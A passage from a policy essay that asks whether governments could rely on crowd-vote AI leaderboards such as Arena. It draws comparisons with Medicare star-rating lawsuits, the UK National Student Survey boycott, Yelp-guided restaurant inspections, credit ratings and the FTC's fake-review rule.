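The 2024 lawsuits were about how far the cut points could move from one year to the next. For most measures that don't come from surveys, CMS's rules limited the change to 5 percentage points. For the 2024 ratings, CMS started removing extreme scores before calculating the cut points. Most of those scores were very low, so removing them raised many cut points. CMS then measured the 5-point limit from the previous year's cut points, recalculated without the extreme scores.

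Suppose last year's cut point was 80% but would have been 84% without the extreme scores, and this year's calculation gives 88%. The limit holds the cut point at 85% if the increase is measured from 80%, but allows the full 88% if it is measured from 84%. A plan that scored 86% gets the extra star only in the first case.

SCAN, a nonprofit insurer, got 3.5 stars for 2024 but would have got 4 under the first method, a difference worth about $250 million. SCAN sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge ruled that CMS had to use the actual cut points. Four days later, a second judge reached the same conclusion in a case brought by the insurer Elevance. Zing Health, a third insurer, had sued over the same method and said it had lost its contract because of its lower rating. It attached both rulings to its *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024).

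Neither judge said that CMS's method was bad, and SCAN accepted that CMS had the power to adopt it. A rating was overturned because CMS had announced the method in advance in the explanatory text published with its rules, but not in the rules themselves. CMS lets insurers appeal against some decisions about their bonuses, but they have to go to court to challenge the method or the cut points.

UnitedHealth sued over a rating because CMS's contractor had marked a single test call as unsuccessful. In November 2024 a judge agreed that the mark broke CMS's own guidelines. He also held that an agency can't legally hand its decisions to a private contractor, according to Healthcare Dive. The government filed an appeal in January 2025 and withdrew it three days later, according to Georgetown Law's case record.

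That second point could matter to an agency that let a private ranking decide a contract. The agency could answer that it used Arena's score only as evidence, as it might use a bidder's credit report. That answer would be more convincing if the score were one item among many than if it decided the contract.

In another case, CMS rounded Elevance's average of 3.749565 down to 3.5 stars (Healthcare Dive). The average was less than half a thousandth of a star below the 3.75 needed for four stars. Elevance said this cost it at least $375 million, according to Novak Jones. The judge rejected Elevance's rounding argument, saying it seemed designed to reach the next star. CMS won because it had written a rounding rule and followed it, but it still had to defend a gap that didn't help patients tell which plan was better.

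### The disputes continue

Unlike the 2024 cases, a later one was about a survey. The insurer Alignment complained that some of its Spanish-speaking members had received the survey in English. Its own research suggested that Spanish speakers rated its plans at least 10% higher than English speakers did, so losing their answers would lower its score. CMS replied that the sample was random and that the survey company had followed the instructions. An appeals court sided with CMS in July 2026, according to Becker's *Alignment loses 2025 star ratings appeal against CMS*.

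The case shows that a survey is easier to challenge or defend when someone knows who received it. Alignment could compare the number of answers in Spanish in 2023 and 2024, and CMS could point to its sampling procedure. A developer who thought that Arena had too few voters from some group would usually have only the language of the prompts as evidence.

A May 2026 ruling could affect how CMS changes its ratings. A judge in Georgia set aside the insurer Clover's 3.5-star rating because CMS had put the details of some measures in its yearly technical notes without first seeking public comment. She reasoned that those details affect how much the government pays. A judge in Texas had earlier rejected a similar argument from the insurer Humana, whose lawyer sent the Georgia ruling to the appeals court (Kimberly (2026), in *Rule 28(j) supplemental authority in Humana v. HHS, No. 25-11302*). Becker's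 reports that CMS recalculated Clover's payments but not everyone else's, and that three more insurers then sued.

If the Georgia judge is right, Medicare probably couldn't tie payments to a ranking whose publisher announces changes to its formula only on the day they take effect. The ruling concerns a law specific to Medicare, so it wouldn't bind a tax office, though a losing bidder might make a similar fairness complaint.

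CMS has kept the star ratings but changed what goes into them. For the 2026 ratings, it cut the weight of measures based on patients' experience, complaints and access to care from 4 to 2, according to PQA, which develops measures of how well patients use medicines. In April 2026 it decided to drop 11 measures, some because nearly all plans scored so well on them that patients couldn't tell the plans apart. Fixed benchmarks for AI models also stop distinguishing between models once nearly all of them score well.

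### The student survey boycott

The National Student Survey asks final-year undergraduates in Britain what they think of their courses. In 2017 the government began using its results in the Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF), which graded universities in England gold, silver or bronze. The government had linked the TEF to higher tuition fees, so students who filled in the survey might be helping their university charge more.

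The National Union of Students called for a boycott, and about 25 students' unions joined. The national response rate fell only from 72% to 68%, according to Times Higher Education's *National Student Survey 2017* (2017). But at twelve universities, fewer than half of the final-year students responded, and the survey's publishers left those universities out of the main results. Applicants lost a source of information about those universities because the government had started using the survey for something else.

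The survey already had critics. Chris Husbands, who chaired the panel that awarded the grades, said he did not think satisfaction was "an accurate proxy for teaching quality" (Times Higher Education, *TEF to limit use of 'flawed' NSS scores*, 2017). According to an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, the Royal Statistical Society said it knew of no statistical association between the two. The society also worried that universities were raising their scores by making courses easier, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

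Husbands had promised in January 2017 that the survey would have only a limited effect on the grades. Later that year Jo Johnson, the universities minister, halved its weight. Van der Velden objected in *Halving the NSS diminishes the student voice in TEF* that students would have less say in how the government judged their teaching, and statistics about institutions would count for more.

Her objection also applies to AI. If a tax office ignored what taxpayers thought of its letters because opinions are a poor measure of accuracy, it could end up with letters that were correct but hard to understand.

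A boycott of Arena is less likely, because its voters have no union and most wouldn't know that a government was using their votes. The more realistic danger is that official use would lead people to start voting. If a French ministry announced that votes would help decide a large contract, some people might vote to help Mistral and others to hurt it. Anyone in the world can vote on Arena, whereas students could only stay away or answer dishonestly about their own university.

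### Restaurant reviews and health inspectors

A city can't inspect every restaurant every week, so it has to decide which to inspect first. In the 2010s, researchers proposed using online reviews to guide that choice. Diners write about dirty tables and upset stomachs, and software can search thousands of reviews for such complaints. Inspectors would still check the kitchens themselves. This is a screening use, similar to the suggestion that regulators could use Arena to find models worth investigating.

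Early results looked promising. In San Francisco, software trained on 71,360 Yelp reviews was later tested on 1,542 restaurants. It flagged 91% of those with a substandard health rating, but only 29% of the restaurants it flagged were substandard. Such a list can still be useful, because the figures imply that only about one restaurant in ten was substandard. An inspector who followed the list would have found one nearly three times as often as by picking restaurants at random.

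Inspectors can already target restaurants that have failed before. *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) tested whether reviews added anything to that knowledge, using data from Seattle. An earlier analysis of the same city had reported that reviews could identify unhygienic restaurants, but it used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, all with very good or very bad results. Telling those extremes apart is much easier than ranking the ordinary restaurants in between.

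When Altenburger and Ho used all the inspections, a restaurant's past record predicted its next result better than its Yelp reviews did. Adding the reviews to the past record didn't significantly improve the predictions.

In separate work, the same two researchers found that using reviews to target inspections could unfairly burden Asian restaurants. If diners are more likely to mention dirt in Asian restaurants than in other equally dirty ones, software that learns from their reviews will send more inspectors to Asian restaurants. The inspectors will then find violations that they would have missed elsewhere, which makes the prediction look correct. Arena partly avoids this kind of bias by hiding the models' names, so voters can't easily mark down a Chinese model for being Chinese. They could still mark down a writing style that is more common in some models than in others.

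A more recent study of restaurants in New York City found that reviews do contain information about problems that diners notice, such as pests, spoiled food and food at the wrong temperature, according to INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026). The reviews contained little information about many less visible problems. The two studies' findings are compatible, since a review can contain real information that is already in inspection records.

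The European Commission could run Altenburger and Ho's test on AI models before relying on Arena for leads. For models it had already examined, it would try to predict the results from training compute and fixed benchmark scores, then check whether adding Arena scores improved the predictions. There seems to be no published study of this kind. If the Arena scores added nothing, officials could ignore them, and if they helped only with chatbots, officials would know not to use them for agents.

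### Credit ratings in financial rules

A credit rating is an expert's opinion, not a crowd's, about whether a borrower will pay its debts. But credit ratings are the best-known case of governments relying on raters paid by those they rate. A company that wants to sell bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. If it doesn't like one agency's opinion, it may be able to go to another, which gives every agency a reason to be generous.

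Federal rules wrote credit ratings into law, for example by barring some investors from buying debt without a high rating. Such an investor needs the rating whether or not it is accurate, so an agency can keep selling ratings even after people begin to doubt them. The same could happen to Arena if developers needed a top-thirty place to sell to the government. They would then have to care about the ranking even if nobody still thought it was informative.

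In the 2000s, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many risky investments based on home loans. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Strips Credit Ratings From Money Market Rule* (2015) describes these inflated ratings as a significant cause of the financial crisis. The federal government had at times relied on ratings that proved highly misleading, according to Lizarraga (2023), then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

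Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and replace them with another standard of creditworthiness (UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*). It removed only the government's requirement that investors use ratings. Borrowers could still pay for their ratings, and investors could still choose to use them.

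The SEC took until 2015 to remove ratings from its main rule on money market funds, which many people use like savings accounts, and until 2023, thirteen years after the Act, to remove them from Regulation M (SEC's *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023)). Regulation M limits trading by banks that are selling new securities, so that they can't push up the price. It used to exempt debt with a good enough rating. The new exemption instead covers debt whose chance of default within a year, as estimated by a credit risk model, is below 0.055%, or about one in 1,800.

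The replacement still has a sharp cut-off, and the bank managing the sale does the calculation, so a conflict of interest remains. But the rule now specifies what is measured, so someone can check afterwards whether debt that passed the test defaulted more often than it should have. An Arena score can't be checked this way because it predicts only how people will vote.

Arena's conflict of interest is probably milder than the agencies' was. Developers can't get the same publicity from another site, and Arena's staff have less room for judgment than a rating committee because the rankings are based on votes. The agencies had been in business for most of a century before the crisis, and many investors thought their reputations would keep them honest.

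### Could the US rule on fake reviews reach bought votes?

In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which bans several kinds of fake and paid reviews. Businesses may not create reviews from people who don't exist, or pay for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. When the FTC adopted the rule, it could ask a court for up to $51,744 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*. The FTC has since prepared a warning letter that gives companies five business days to explain how they will comply (Kopec (2025), in *2025 Fake Review Warning Template*).

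If an AI developer paid people to recognise its model on Arena and vote for it, the rule could apply. It covers ratings without text, which suggests that a click could count. The developer would also be paying for a particular opinion, which the rule forbids.

The developer's lawyers would have good replies, though. The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation published on a site that collects and displays such evaluations. Arena displays scores calculated from thousands of votes and doesn't usually publish each one as a review. A vote also compares two products, and an honest voter doesn't know which products they are. The FTC appears never to have applied the rule to an AI ranking, so it's uncertain whether the rule would cover one.

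In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, 696 rigged votes moved a model from second place to first. If the rule did apply, and each vote counted as a violation, those votes could cost the developer about $36 million at the 2024 maximum penalty. A court could set a much lower figure, but the risk would discourage a large company with a lot to lose. It would do less to discourage a foreign developer with no business in the United States, or unpaid fans who vote dishonestly.

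Even if votes aren't reviews, the FTC could use its general power against deceptive business practices to bring a case against a developer that bought votes and then advertised its rank to American customers.

The rule does much less about what developers have done. Testing ten versions and publishing the best involves no fake votes, and neither does advertising a rank that a slightly different version earned. Online sellers do something similar, called review hijacking, when they attach an old product's good reviews to a new one. The FTC considered banning this but left the ban out of the final rule, according to Crowell & Moring. A tax office therefore can't rely on the rule to ensure that it gets the model people voted for.

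### Comparing the ratings

The table compares how the ratings work. The first row covers both the hospital survey and the surveys of insurance members.

| Rating | Sampling | Identity checks | Adjustment | Funding | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patient surveys | Random | Names from hospital or insurer records | Patient mix | Government, hospitals and insurers | Limited; then the courts |
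| National Student Survey | All final-year students | Names from university records | TEF allowed for student mix | Public bodies | TEF grade, on procedure only |
| Restaurant reviews | Self-selected | Account | None for who writes | Mostly advertising | Owner can report a review |
| Credit ratings | None; analysts decide | Registered agencies | Analysts' judgment | Mostly the borrowers | Borrower can ask the agency to reconsider |
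| Arena | Self-selected | Filters for bots and odd voting | Style, but not who votes | Developers and investors | No procedure described |
| compar:IA | Self-selected | No account needed | None for who votes | French state | No procedure described |

Arena and compar:IA most resemble restaurant reviews, the only ratings discussed here that officials can use without anyone's permission and whose method they cannot influence. They least resemble the patient surveys, which are also the ratings tied to the most money.

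Who funds a rating matters less when an outside body oversees the work. A hospital can choose and pay the company that surveys its own patients, and CMS manages this apparent conflict of interest by approving the companies, training them every year, visiting their offices and checking their data for odd patterns. Arena could become more trustworthy without changing its customers if an outside body had similar powers over it. No such body exists, and Arena would have to agree to the inspections or a law would have to require them.

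### Where the comparison with patients fails

A patient rates care that they received and the government is paying for, so the patient has seen at least part of what the government bought. An Arena voter rates answers to a prompt of their own choosing, which may be a request for a poem they don't need, and the tax office isn't buying those answers.

The hospital survey also covers only matters that patients are well placed to judge. Patients report whether staff explained a new medicine, for instance, but the choice of medicine is left to doctors. An Arena voter has to combine everything, including facts they can't check, into one choice.

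A tax office could copy the patient survey more closely once it had bought a model. Each month, it could ask a random sample of people who had received letters whether they understood what to do next and whether they had needed to call the office. The answers would come too late to help choose between bidders, but the office could use them when deciding whether to renew the contract.

In some ways an Arena vote is better evidence than a patient's rating. Few patients have had the same operation in two hospitals, so most have little to compare their care with, and they know the hospital's name and reputation. An Arena voter sees two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them.

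Hospitals also change much more slowly than AI models. CMS bases a hospital's published score on a full year of surveys, and for payment it compares that year with one two years earlier. If surveys of AI users took a year to collect, the supplier would often have replaced the model by the time they were finished.
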